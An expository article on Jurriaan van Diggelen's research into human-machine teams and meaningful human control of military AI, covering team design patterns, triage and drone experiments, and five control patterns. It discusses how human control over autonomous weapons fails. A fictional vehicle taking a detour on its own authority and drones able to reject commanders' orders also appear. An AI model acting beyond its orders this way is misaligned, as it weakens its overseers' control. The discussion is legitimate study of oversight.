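# Jurriaan van Diggelen on human-machine teaming and meaningful human control of military AI

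## Who is Jurriaan van Diggelen, and what problem does he work on?

Jurriaan van Diggelen is a researcher at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. He studies how people and AI systems can work together as teams, and how people can keep control of military AI. The second subject is usually called meaningful human control, the requirement that people rather than machines make the morally important decisions, under conditions that let them decide well. Most of his work is joint, much of it with TNO colleagues such as Karel van den Bosch and Mark Neerincx.

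The problem is fairly recent. The armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised many ethical questions, but a remote operator decided every weapon release. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that control becomes a separate issue only when a machine has some freedom to decide what it does. Armed forces have reasons to want such machines, because an operator may not be able to make a decision when one is needed. Radio contact may fail in a tunnel or because the enemy is jamming it. Events may move too fast for a remote operator, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. A swarm may contain more robots than there are people to steer them.

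### From software agents to human-machine teams

Van Diggelen first worked on communication between machines. His doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *Achieving semantic interoperability in multi-agent systems* (2007), deals with agents that lack a common vocabulary. In this field, an agent is a software system or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts with some independence. Each agent describes the world with its own ontology, a set of concepts and names for them, and the many developers of an open system are very unlikely to agree on a single ontology beforehand. He proposed that the agents build a shared vocabulary as they communicate, and only as much of it as they need.

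The protocol has three layers. Agents begin with ordinary messages. If a message contains a concept that the receiver lacks, they drop to a second layer, where the sender transmits a definition, such as "a tram is a rail vehicle that runs in the street". If the receiver has no concept of a rail vehicle either, they drop to the lowest layer, where the sender points to examples. Van Diggelen proved properties of the protocol mathematically, ran simulations to check that the shared vocabulary stayed minimal, and tried it on internet news agents, which exchanged information about articles despite their mismatched ontologies. The journal article *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, 2007) describes the same system, called ANEMONE.

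If a person replaces one of the agents, the task resembles his later one, in which two parties that describe the world differently have to understand each other well enough to get a job done. In 2009 he co-authored *From tools to teammates* with Jeffrey Bradshaw and others, and the title fits most of his work since. A teammate has to follow instructions, as a tool does, but also keep track of what the others are doing and why.

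The practical reason for the shift, according to *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021), is that AI "hardly ever functions in isolation". People instruct it, correct it and interpret its output, so it also needs some ability to work in a team. TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), a portrait of the researcher Anthia Solaki, gives an example of what goes wrong without that ability. A soldier is on a critical mission with a trusted teammate who can still perform every technical task but suddenly no longer understands why the soldier is taking cover.

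TNO does this research for clients. TNO's *Human machine teaming* describes a department that helps clients in defence, safety and other fields design, develop and buy technology, and that studies how working with machines affects people's performance, behaviour and motivation. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* lists the Dutch Ministry of Defence, NATO and several universities as partners. The ministry also pays for part of van Diggelen's work. In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues call it "our customer" for a project on robots that work alongside soldiers. The ministry wants autonomous robots and has committed itself to keeping meaningful human control over them, which helps explain why the research is mostly about how to build such systems responsibly and only occasionally about whether to build them.

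### Agents, teams and moral decisions

A human-machine team, also called a human-agent team, is one or more people and one or more agents working together over time towards a shared goal. A car that drives itself on the highway is an agent, and it forms such a team with its driver. In a military example, a drone surveys an area at low altitude while a soldier follows the images, and civilians come into view. Staying low allows a thorough inspection, but climbing would leave the civilians more privacy.

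Van Diggelen and colleagues call choosing between the two a moral decision, meaning one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. The definition deliberately includes deciding to do nothing or to leave the matter to someone else, as well as decisions whose effects appear only later in a chain of events. For example, software that labels approaching contacts as friendly or hostile doesn't fire a weapon, but an officer may well open fire based on the label.

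The car example shows why handing such decisions to a person is not enough. Suppose the car gets into difficult traffic and abruptly returns control to the driver, who has neither the time nor the situation awareness (an accurate understanding of what is happening) to do anything useful. The driver, who was never in control, then takes the blame for a design fault.

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions an existing example, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that carries an explosive warhead and can find and attack a target, such as a radar emitter, on its own.

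It is harder to say whether such a weapon *makes* a moral decision or only carries one out. For Van Diggelen and colleagues, a guided torpedo that hits its target is carrying out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the acoustic signature of a certain type of ship has a less precise instruction, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has a vaguer one still. They find no sharp boundary between these cases, and leave it to expert judgement whether a machine has real freedom in interpreting its orders.

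### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Van Diggelen did not coin the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces it to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, and specifically to *Killer Robots* (Boillot, 2013), a critique of UK policy. The British government had told parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence wrote that an unmanned aircraft could fire using its own sensors, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the system weighed the legal principles properly. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" meant little without further detail, and asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. This required at least adequate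 information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

Accounts of when the phrase "meaningful human control" was first used differ, partly because Article 36's own pages give different dates. The critique is dated 19 April 2013, but the press release, Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), gives its release date as 23 April. Either way, the phrase is older than the United Nations talks, which are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. It reached the talks in November 2013 through Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). The first expert meeting followed in May 2014, with delegations from 87 countries.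 The heading of Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* wrongly dates that meeting to 2015, but the organisation's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) confirm the year as 2014.

Many states at the meeting welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it first. Nobody had to agree on what it meant, which was partly intentional. Article 36 (2016) bases the phrase on the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer says so, without understanding the situation, is not in control either. "Meaningful" control therefore requires more than pressing the button, and Article 36 left states to negotiate how much more. In another paper, Article 36 calls the term a "placeholder".

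Much of the disagreement is about what people are supposed to control. The original wording said "over individual attacks", but as UNIDIR noted, the phrase soon circulated without those words, and readers took it to mean control over weapon systems, or over the functions of selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch (2016) takes the latter view. The missing words matter because the law of war requires people to judge each attack in its circumstances. Article 36 worries that if a machine can move from target to target over a wide area and a long time, and all of this is called one attack, people will make a single early judgement instead of many.

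"Control" is no clearer. To some, it means that an operator monitors the system and makes every decision to attack. Others think that sound design and predictable behaviour can be enough, without a person approving each strike, so a weapon that chooses its own targets could still count as under control.

Governments have also preferred their own terms to "meaningful human control". The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United Kingdom used to refer simply to human control but has since moved to "context-appropriate human involvement", as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records. This reluctance is partly political. CNAS (2015), an American think tank, introduces the phrase as one coined by people who want a ban, and Article 36 was indeed a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. There are also practical reasons.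 UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of standards proposed in 2014. Article 36 answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that "appropriate" is just as vague, which seems right. UNIDIR adds that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

Van Diggelen and colleagues tie meaningful human control to moral decisions instead of attacks. This lets them apply the phrase to an unarmed surveillance drone or classification software, well outside the debate where it began. The phrase is still vague, though, because it is unclear when a machine is making a moral decision. The example of the naval mine does not settle this.

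### Three perspectives on AI

In *Meaningful Human Control*, a talk at a seminar of NATO's centre for command and control, Van Diggelen (2019) sorted people who worry about control of AI into three camps, each with its own control problem and remedy.

The techno-centric camp expects AI to outgrow human intelligence and wants to control a superintelligence by programming human values into it. The slides illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. The human-centric camp worries more about crude models with too much power over people, and wants society to use AI sparingly. The slides' example here is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington who lost her job along with 205 others because of a low score from an assessment model called IMPACT. Wysocki suspected that her pupils' previous school had tampered with their test results, making them appear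 to do worse in her class. The model's workings were a corporate secret.

The third perspective looks at people and machines together. On this view, bringing AI into teams, organisations and society inevitably disturbs the balance between autonomy and control, so people should detect undesirable developments and redirect them. This is the least definite instruction of the three, because it describes supervision with no end point, while the other two at least say what to do to the machine. It also leads into van Diggelen's own subject, and the talk went on to human-machine teams and team design patterns, which are reusable diagrams for dividing work between people and machines.

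Peeters and colleagues, with van Diggelen as second author, use the same division a year later but define the camps by whether they locate "true intelligence" in mature AI systems, in human beings, or in the collective of both. They also go beyond the slides by comparing each view with evidence from seven fields, including games, self-driving cars, finance and military robots.

Results from games support the techno-centrists. Training on human sample games made AlphaGo learn faster but play worse. In chess, a person with a computer could for some years beat the best computer playing alone, but machines now outperform any human-AI team. The paper reports these results but argues that games are closed worlds with fixed rules and clear winners, whereas goals and rules shift in open settings such as traffic or medicine. None of the AI systems it examined in open settings could do the whole job,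 and people still had to handle rare events and combine information from different sources.

That was an observation about the systems of 2020. This argument for teaming gets weaker wherever a machine can do the whole job well by itself. The moral argument does not depend on performance, since one can hold that a person should decide about life and death even where a machine would perform better. Van Diggelen's later work on military AI relies mainly on this moral argument.

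The best evidence for the collective view is side effects that studying one user or one program would not reveal. Navigation services such as Waze and TomTom spread cars over the road network to improve everyone's arrival time, and in doing so disrupt local roads. Peeters and colleagues propose a design framework that draws on all three perspectives rather than choosing one, so that developers check for effects on both the individual user and society. Some of Van Diggelen's later joint work also looks at society as a whole. TU Delft lists a 2024 handbook chapter he co-wrote, with Frank Flemisch as first author, on the balance of humans and AI-based systems in "our global society and environment".

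Van Diggelen has said rather little about the techno-centrists' main worry. In the 2023 chapter, he and his colleagues adopt NATO's division of AI into systems that follow preprogrammed instructions, systems that learn from data, and systems that adapt to their social surroundings. They consider adding a fourth category for artificial general intelligence, which could match people across all intellectual tasks, and for superintelligence beyond it. They expect such systems to create control problems "of an unprecedented nature", but leave them out because it is unclear whether, when and in which form they will appear. Van Diggelen took a similar line in the 2020 paper, which cites interviews with 23 leading researchers and entrepreneurs whose estimates for general AI varied widely.

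This limits the scope of the work and is not a prediction that general AI will not arrive. The chapter's methods are therefore for machines less capable overall than the people who direct them. At one point the chapter comes close to considering machines beyond that limit. It says that where highly capable machines act in complex settings, giving them human values in advance might be the only feasible form of control. The 2019 talk had attributed that remedy to the techno-centrists.

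## How does he design machines as team members, and do their explanations help?

Van Diggelen starts with the team and designs the machine to fit it. His main tool is the team design pattern, a reusable diagram of who does what. The idea goes back to the architect Christopher Alexander, whose *A Pattern Language* collected reusable building solutions. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns* (2019), Van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues proposed a library of such patterns for teams. Designers would choose from it when building a system, and the machines would use the patterns during operation to help the team develop and to deal with problems as they arose. TU Delft's *Team Design Patterns*, an overview of this work, mentions examples from space flight and railways, including a huddle for solving problems together. The scheme also covers destructive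 patterns, which a team would want to recognise and stop.

### How the diagrams work

The notation comes from *Team Design Patterns* (2019), by van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson. Round figures are people and angular ones are machines. In later versions, each block a figure lifts is a task, and two figures lifting the same block are doing the task together. A solid-coloured head means mental work on the task itself, and a dotted head means indirect work, such as watching a machine in case it needs help.

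The diagrams also show how a team moves from one arrangement to another. In van Diggelen and colleagues' example, "phased autonomy", a person first does the work by hand and then passes it to the machine. They point out that designers often overlook that the handover is a separate phase, and that even when the machine does nearly everything, the person still keeps a little attention on it in case they have to take over again.

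Each diagram has a written specification. In *Human and AI*, a talk at a Dutch human factors conference, Van Diggelen (2019) showed one for operating a machine remotely. Remote operation suits a machine with little autonomy when skilled operators are available. It provides a single, clear point of control but puts a heavy load on the operator. The specification gives the operator an engagement level of 1.0 for steering, and the machine levels of 0.1 for steering and 1.0 for carrying out instructions. He wanted a sketch simple enough to discuss with anyone involved, but structured enough to develop into a formal description.

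### A surveillance drone meets civilians

The 2023 chapter on military teams adds symbols for moral decisions. Ordinary tasks are blue, and tasks that involve a moral decision are red with an exclamation mark. A heart marks an actor that can make moral decisions, and people always have one. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), a study that van Diggelen co-authored, also uses half a heart for a machine that can recognise a moral decision but not resolve it.

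Van Diggelen and colleagues apply this to their example of the drone and the civilians. In one arrangement, the drone surveys the area by itself while a person watches. When the person sees civilians, they take over and choose between thorough inspection and privacy. This lets them decide with the actual scene in view, but they have to keep watching through long stretches when nothing happens, and the radio link has to work when they are needed.

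A person can also make the moral decision before take-off, by ruling that the drone may not fly low over civilians. The drone then follows this rule during the mission. Deciding in advance gives the person time to think and works without a radio link. However, the person has to foresee what the drone may meet, and the rule would still apply if the civilians turned out to need help. The rule also works only if the drone's image recognition can identify civilians.

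Alternatively, the drone detects that a situation is morally sensitive and alerts a person, who then decides. Nobody has to watch all the time. But if the software overlooks civilians, the person is not alerted and never learns that there was a decision to make, whereas someone who was watching might have noticed them.

The choice between these arrangements depends mostly on the radio link, the detection software and how predictable the area is. A commander can also combine a rule made beforehand with a last-minute check. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that patterns alone "do not guarantee" control. Somebody still has to make sure, for example, that a handover doesn't surprise the operator, and the authors say researchers do not yet understand these conditions well enough.

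### Should a machine make the moral decision itself?

Another version of the drone would use a computational model of morality to decide how high to fly over civilians, with no person involved. Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent. In *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone could build a fully autonomous one.

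Some critics consider such machines incompatible with meaningful human control, however well they work. A machine feels no grief, fear or regret, so its model may be only a shallow simulation of morality. The 2023 chapter gives the machine an angular heart to make this point. One could reply that people control the machine's decisions indirectly if every value in its model came from them. The chapter doesn't choose between these positions, although its definition of meaningful human control rules out machines that make moral decisions.

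The disagreement is about what it means to give a machine values. It might be like launching a guided torpedo, which leaves the decision with people, or more like appointing a deputy, who has to judge cases that nobody discussed beforehand. The second comparison seems closer for any machine that works in a complex setting, because fixed instructions can't cover every case there. In the 2021 study, however, van Diggelen and his co-authors were more permissive, writing that a team could be under meaningful human control even if only the machines acted during the operation, as long as the team's behaviour fitted human values and ethical guidelines and people experienced control.

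The experiments so far have used much cruder models than this debate suggests. In the 2021 study, a software agent decided which patients in an overcrowded hospital should get a bed. It gave each patient a base score for symptoms (1 for mild, 2 for average, 3 for severe), then adjusted it according to the user's answers to four questions about age, profession, gender and family situation. Each answer could add or subtract 0.25. The agent sent patients with a total of at least 2.5 to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 to an ordinary ward, and the rest home.

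So if a user gave priority to women and to people with children, a mother with average symptoms would reach 2.5 and go to intensive care. The version of the agent meant to recognise moral decisions would not have flagged this, because it passed patients to a person only if two of them had the same score and one bed was left. The researchers kept the rules simple to make the experiment manageable, but the example shows how easily a machine can miss the moral part of a decision that looks routine.

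### From diagrams to software

Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) proposed the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer (SAIL), software that sits between people and an existing autonomous system and handles the teamwork. For example, a drone keeps its own programs for navigation and object detection, and SAIL adds modules that decide things such as what to tell the operator and when.

The parts exchange messages in a dedicated language, HATCL, in which every message has a stated purpose, such as to inform, request, propose or reject. People and machines can use it to make work agreements, which require or forbid one of them to do something under certain conditions. One example in the paper forbids a drone to fly above a village, similar to the height rule in the civilian example.

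A developer then has to connect the agreement to the drone's program with a "semantic anchor". Suppose an operator wants to forbid left turns. If the program has a setting that permits left turns, the anchor switches it off. If the program steers by a map of desirable positions, the anchor lowers the value of the positions on the left. The authors had no solution for neural networks, which spread each concept over many elements. This is a serious gap, since many modern AI systems are neural networks.

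This language deliberately leaves orders open to objection. A drone ordered back to the command post can reply that its battery is too low, or that the route would expose it to enemy fire, and suggest an alternative. It can also reject a work agreement. Good teammates do this too, but it is hard to reconcile with human control, because a commander who forbids low flights for moral reasons presumably does not want to give the drone a choice. General policies, which the authors compare to laws, would suit that case better.

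The researchers built a demonstration in which a base commander works with a swarm of simulated drones around a military compound. The software decides whether and how to report an event by estimating how relevant it is, how busy the commander is and what the commander already knows. The screens stay almost empty until something suspicious appears. Then the drones' camera images open, and the commander and the drones classify the object together. The paper reports no test with users and leaves methods of validation to future work.

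The Collaborative Intelligence Analysis tool, described in the paper on information agents, reached a similar stage. An information agent works entirely in cyberspace, for example by searching social media or camera streams. Users have to find out whether an unknown drone that appeared near a military site was preparing an attack, was spying or was just a false alarm. They can do the analysis by hand, leave it to simulated agents or work with them.

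The agents work much faster alone, but then the user cannot correct their mistakes, keep them out of sensitive sources or point them in a promising direction. Van Diggelen and colleagues built all three modes and planned to use the tool to compare patterns, but had no results yet.

### Do explanations help?

The SAIL paper lists explanation among the functions that a machine teammate needs. *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018), with van Diggelen as fourth author, distinguishes two levels of explanation. A perceptual explanation covers how a machine got from its data to what it recognises, and a cognitive one covers the reasoning behind its behaviour. In the drone example, a perceptual explanation would cover why the drone took a figure for a civilian, and a cognitive one why it then climbed. The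 paper also separates how an explanation is produced, how it is communicated and how a person receives it. The framework was still being developed and tested in transport, health care and defence, so it does not answer whether explanations help.

The 2021 hospital study tested an agent's explanations with experienced ambulance nurses. Each nurse played a doctor during a pandemic and had to send patients to intensive care, a ward or home while beds ran out. The nurses worked alone and in three patterns with the agent, which either gave advice, divided the patients between itself and the nurse, or decided everything under the nurse's supervision. Depending on the pattern, the agent explained how confident it was, which facts about a patient had mattered, or why it preferred one option to another. The researchers asked the nurses to think aloud and interviewed them.

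The nurses found the simulation believable. They made little use of the explanations during the task, but afterwards called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the nurses may have had too little time or trusted the agent too much. The nurses also felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences of a decision appeared much later. Because the agent gave explanations in all three patterns, the study cannot show what difference the explanations made.

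A Radboud University thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, used a similar triage task with an advising agent that gave no explanations. Participants did not correct for the agent's bias. The experiment compared biased with unbiased agents and had no condition with explanations, so it does not show whether explanations would have helped.

Some of van Diggelen's colleagues made that comparison without him. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, studied a pattern in which team members ask one another to take over tasks. The member who receives a request considers skill, distance and workload before accepting. A refusal is hard to interpret without an explanation, because the other agent may be too busy, too far away or bad at the task.

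They first tried the pattern in a simulation where five software agents repaired a damaged ship. When the agents exchanged tasks according to skill, they finished 46% faster on average in an easy scenario and 43% faster in a difficult one. The improvement was somewhat smaller when they also considered distance and workload. But all the agents had perfect knowledge of one another's skills, which a person joining the team would not have.

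The main experiment therefore tested whether explanations improve a person's mental model, their understanding of how a teammate works and what it will do. The researchers recruited 44 people and excluded eight because of technical problems. Each participant did two simulated tasks, ship repair and a search for victims in damaged buildings. The agents explained their requests and answers in only one of the two tasks.

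Participants who received explanations were better at predicting when an agent would request, accept or refuse a task. Their average score was 0.74 out of 1, against 0.59 without explanations (p = 0.03). They also gave more valid reasons for exchanging tasks, 7.67 on average against 4.67. But they were no better at saying which agent was best for a task, or which task was best for an agent. Because the study used so many measures, one result with p = 0.03 is modest evidence, although the reasons participants gave also suggest that explanations helped.

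Schadd and colleagues conclude that the better mental models did not lead to better team performance. However, they report only how smoothly participants thought the collaboration went, which did not differ, and give no completion times for the teams with people. The result for mental effort is also unclear, since the effect of explanations is listed as significant in the paper's table but described as only a trend in its text.

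Explanations seem to help people predict a machine, at least in a simulation where they can see all their teammates. None of these studies shows that explanations help a team perform better. The nurses' behaviour also suggests that military users under time pressure may ignore explanations just when a wrong decision would do the most harm.

### How well tested are the patterns?

Researchers often define team design patterns as "proven solutions", but the advantages and disadvantages listed in a pattern may be only hypotheses. The 2021 hospital study says this is true of its own three patterns. Some earlier patterns by Neerincx, van Diggelen and van Breda (2016) had a label showing whether they were still under construction or had support, such as an experiment. TU Delft describes this labelling scheme, which would be useful across the field.

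Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons of team designs. In February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19, 21 people without a medical background did the triage task in four rounds of 16 patients, with three intensive care beds and six ward beds. They worked alone first and then, in random order, with an agent that advised them, an agent that divided the patients with them, and an agent that made every decision itself, following their instructions. When the agent advised or shared the work, participants felt more engaged, had more control and complied better with the ethical guidelines. When it made every decision, they felt less moral burden and found the collaboration less believable.

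This supports keeping people involved, but the result on guidelines needs careful interpretation. In the autonomous rounds, compliance depended on the agent's triage rules, so a better program could have scored higher without giving anyone more control. Van den Bosch and colleagues also call compliance a weak measure, because a system can follow the rules by coincidence. The lower moral burden could mean either that the agent relieved people of a painful task or that they no longer felt the decisions were theirs.

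A larger experiment by colleagues suggests the same thing. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), 72 participants fought simulated fires with an agent that divided the decisions between itself and them. When the agent was less autonomous, participants had more moral trust, agreed with it more and had more meaningful human control. Both this and the triage study were simulations, and neither shows how trained soldiers would respond over weeks of working with the same machine.

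The patterns have been more successful as a common language. Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023) worked in the other direction, extracting general, reusable patterns from the concrete designs of four applications. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, used patterns to design control of uncrewed naval vessels. They drew up one in which the machine proposes tasks and a person chooses, and another in which the person sets goals and the machine acts on them.

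Two naval experts tried an interface for each and had no clear favourite, because each worked better in some situations. The researchers then combined the two, so that the vessels gather and interpret information largely by themselves but wait for human approval before any safety-critical action. Two more experts assessed the new version, and their answers confirmed that the best level of automation depends on the stage of the decision. The patterns let designers discuss a specific division of authority with naval experts and then change it. Four experts are enough to improve a design but not to show that it works at sea, and van Tuijn and colleagues add that building a coherent set of patterns is still difficult.

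The weakness extends to the whole field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 paper by Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, says that researchers lack agreed requirements for good studies and that their work is often disconnected from practical use. Most of the simulated test environments in one review had been used only once or twice, so results are hard to compare. The paper recommends shared test environments and a common library of team design patterns. Van Diggelen and his colleagues had proposed such a library six years earlier.

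## When are people in control of a military AI system, on his account?

The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues defines meaningful human control by two conditions. People must be able to make all the moral decisions, which takes enough time, information and situation awareness, and machines must not make any, although they may carry out decisions that people have already made. The first condition is needed because a team design pattern can assign every moral decision to a person and still leave that person unable to decide well. In a summary he wrote alone for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, van Diggelen likewise gives the human the role of "moral agent" in the team.

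Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that control in this sense emerges from many people and machines interacting over time, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the machine alone. Their chapter cites an analysis that divides the use of force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. People at each stage make moral decisions with what they know at the time, and each order makes an earlier one more precise or redirects it.

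Control does not guarantee a good decision. In one of the chapter's examples, from Afghanistan, Taliban fighters shoot at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building that may contain families. The soldiers can call in an air strike, approach and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The rules about sparing civilians and keeping harm proportionate offer them little guidance. By the chapter's definition, soldiers who choose badly may still have been in full control.

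### Deciding during the operation or before it

People exercise real-time control during the situation that calls for a moral decision. They exercise prior control by setting instructions, limits or goals beforehand for the machine to follow, such as the ban on flying low over civilians in the surveillance example.

As the surveillance example showed, prior control gives people time to think, while real-time control lets them see the actual scene, though perhaps with only seconds to decide. The longer the interval between the order and the event, the less people know about what the machine will encounter. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and using real-time control for last-minute changes. That is sensible for problems people can foresee. Handling unforeseen problems depends on someone being available at the last minute, and armed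 forces often want autonomous machines because no one will be available then.

### Five patterns of control

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, developed this distinction into five patterns. Each depends on a particular state of mind in the person in control. Each pattern is harder to design and test than the one before it, and responsibility is harder to assign. Van Diggelen and his colleagues do not rank the patterns by merit, but they want a compelling reason before anyone uses a more complex one.

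In **real-time control**, one operator directs or supervises a robot that responds immediately. The operator needs situation awareness, which van Diggelen and his co-authors extend to ethical and legal facts. An operator who knows exactly where a small reconnaissance drone is, but not that it is filming people at home, would lack this awareness. Real-time control also fails when the connection drops or events move too fast for the operator, even if a person is in charge. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that a human supervisor may be ineffective if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities.

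**Distributed real-time control** spreads the work over several people. Van Diggelen and his colleagues give the example of the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together in a ground station and talk to a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst elsewhere. Each may know only part of the situation, as long as the group has the complete picture. They therefore need good communication with one another as well as with the aircraft. The group has failed if the analyst notices civilians and the pilot doesn't hear of it in time.

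Under **prior control**, the operator gives precise instructions hours or even days ahead, and the robot then acts without reporting back. Because this needs no live connection, it suits missions that require radio silence. The operator needs anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee the situations a machine may meet once it has its instructions. Van Diggelen and his co-authors give the example of someone at a base who sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone then comes across a funeral procession that nobody thought of, the operator may have lost control.

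With **goal-based control**, the operator sets a goal and lets the machine choose its actions. Besides anticipatory awareness, the operator needs system understanding, which means knowing how the machine will pursue the goal in different circumstances. Drivers who type a destination into a navigation system understand it well enough, because they know the route will follow roads and obey traffic rules, even though they don't know the algorithm. This pattern fails when the machine pursues its goal in a way the operator could not have predicted. An order such as "win the battle" is far too ambiguous for goal-based control.

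Van Diggelen and his co-authors introduce goal-based control for surroundings too unpredictable for exact instructions. But goal-based control depends on anticipatory awareness, which they say is nearly impossible when surroundings are extremely unpredictable. The pattern must therefore be meant for moderately unpredictable surroundings, where the details are uncertain but a person can still foresee what kinds of thing may happen.

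**Human-machine teaming** is meant for the cases beyond that range. People and machines coordinate only when they need to and otherwise work without contact. In the paper's example, two robots scout a house. One finds a hidden compartment, the other finds a man in a closet, and two soldiers follow up. The soldiers need "justified team trust", well-founded confidence that the robots will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. This trust grows slowly, and the soldiers have to stay ready to step in. If they trust a robot more than its behaviour warrants, they lose control without noticing. The machines need "teaming intelligence", which includes understanding what their teammates know and how the tasks depend on one another.

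The five patterns are a selection from a larger set, which the authors obtain by asking three questions about any system:

- What do people control: the machine's actions, its goals, or an activity they share with it?
- When do they control it: during the task, beforehand, or on and off, as in a team?
- Who is in control: one person, several people, or people together with machines?

Three answers to each of the three questions give 27 combinations. Lane assistance in a car, for example, is control of actions, during the task, by a person and a machine. Steering a ship by setting waypoints is control of goals, during the task, by one person. Van Diggelen and his co-authors call all 27 combinations viable. They chose five, covering the classes of military system that people argue about most, and admit that the choice may seem "somewhat arbitrary". Some of the others are hard to imagine, though,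 such as a shared activity that one person controls entirely in advance.

### The Harpy and the "slaughterbot"

Van Diggelen and his co-authors apply their account to two weapons that look much alike. Both are drones that destroy themselves in the attack and use lethal force on orders someone gave beforehand.

Van Diggelen and his co-authors discuss the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars. As they describe it, the user specifies a radar's signature, and the Harpy then searches for up to two hours and attacks without further intervention. They accept that the user is in control if the instructions are detailed and the user has correctly foreseen the situation. The limited flight time helps, because the user has to think only two hours ahead. They note that the Harpy is not designed for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

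The other weapon is a fictional one from *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film made to raise awareness about arms control. Swarms of cheap microdrones use facial images to hunt political opponents. To be in control, the user would have to know whether a drone would attack someone surrounded by bystanders, how it would tell similar people apart, and what it would do if it could not see a face clearly. The authors think it unlikely that any user could know all this, and they reject the weapon as insufficiently controllable and unethical. Users cannot rely on trust in the manufacturer or the certifying agency either, because both are too far from the attack to have made the moral decision.

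Van Diggelen and his co-authors attribute the difference to the kind of instruction, since the Harpy receives detailed directions and the microdrone only a loosely defined goal. This explanation is less convincing than their verdict, because a radar signature and a photograph both describe a target and leave the machine to find it. They also place actions and goals on a continuum themselves. The more important difference seems to be how well a user can predict what will happen. A military radar is easier to recognise than a face, and a commander can keep the Harpy away from cities, though people could still walk up to the radar during those two hours. Their approval of the Harpy therefore depends on the setting, and would not hold if someone launched one over a town.

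### Making a decision or carrying it out?

As the naval mine case showed, van Diggelen and colleagues find no sharp boundary between making a moral decision and carrying one out. Their definition is still worded strictly, excluding any autonomous behaviour by the machine that influences the decision's outcome. Taken literally, this would exclude all goal-based control, as well as the Harpy, whose search determines which radar it hits and who is nearby at the time. The five patterns rely on a looser test of whether the person could foresee what the machine would do. Designers can at least investigate that, but it turns a ban on moral decisions by machines into a matter of degree.

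*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional mission in which a commander orders an unmanned vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle must put concealment before speed, and report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour on its own authority, and the commander approves this afterwards. The detour affects the soldier's chances of survival, so choosing it is a moral decision in van Diggelen's sense, and it is hard to say that the commander had already made that decision.

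Hussein Abbass, who wrote the five patterns with two colleagues, also co-wrote this paper. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless call meaningful human control a limiting concept that assumes micromanagement, and would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which the machine acts freely within the commander's intent. Their criticism applies to real-time control, but much less to prior and goal-based control, which already allow the machine to act alone. The main disagreement is over the detour, which Hepworth and colleagues present as a success for the machine's initiative but which looks like a gap in the order on van Diggelen's account.

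### Can control disappear in hindsight?

According to van Diggelen and colleagues, people have exercised prior control if what they anticipated matches what the machine encounters. Suppose two commanders send identical drones over similar villages with the same careful instructions, and only one drone meets a funeral procession, which neither commander anticipated. By this definition, the commander whose drone met the procession was not in control and the other was, although both knew and did the same things.

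This is awkward for anyone who has to approve a mission before it starts. Elsewhere the paper uses a standard that is easier to apply in advance: the operator should understand how the system would behave "in all likely scenarios". The two commanders are equal by that standard, and the question is whether a competent person would have thought of a funeral. This standard seems better, although someone still has to decide which scenarios are likely.

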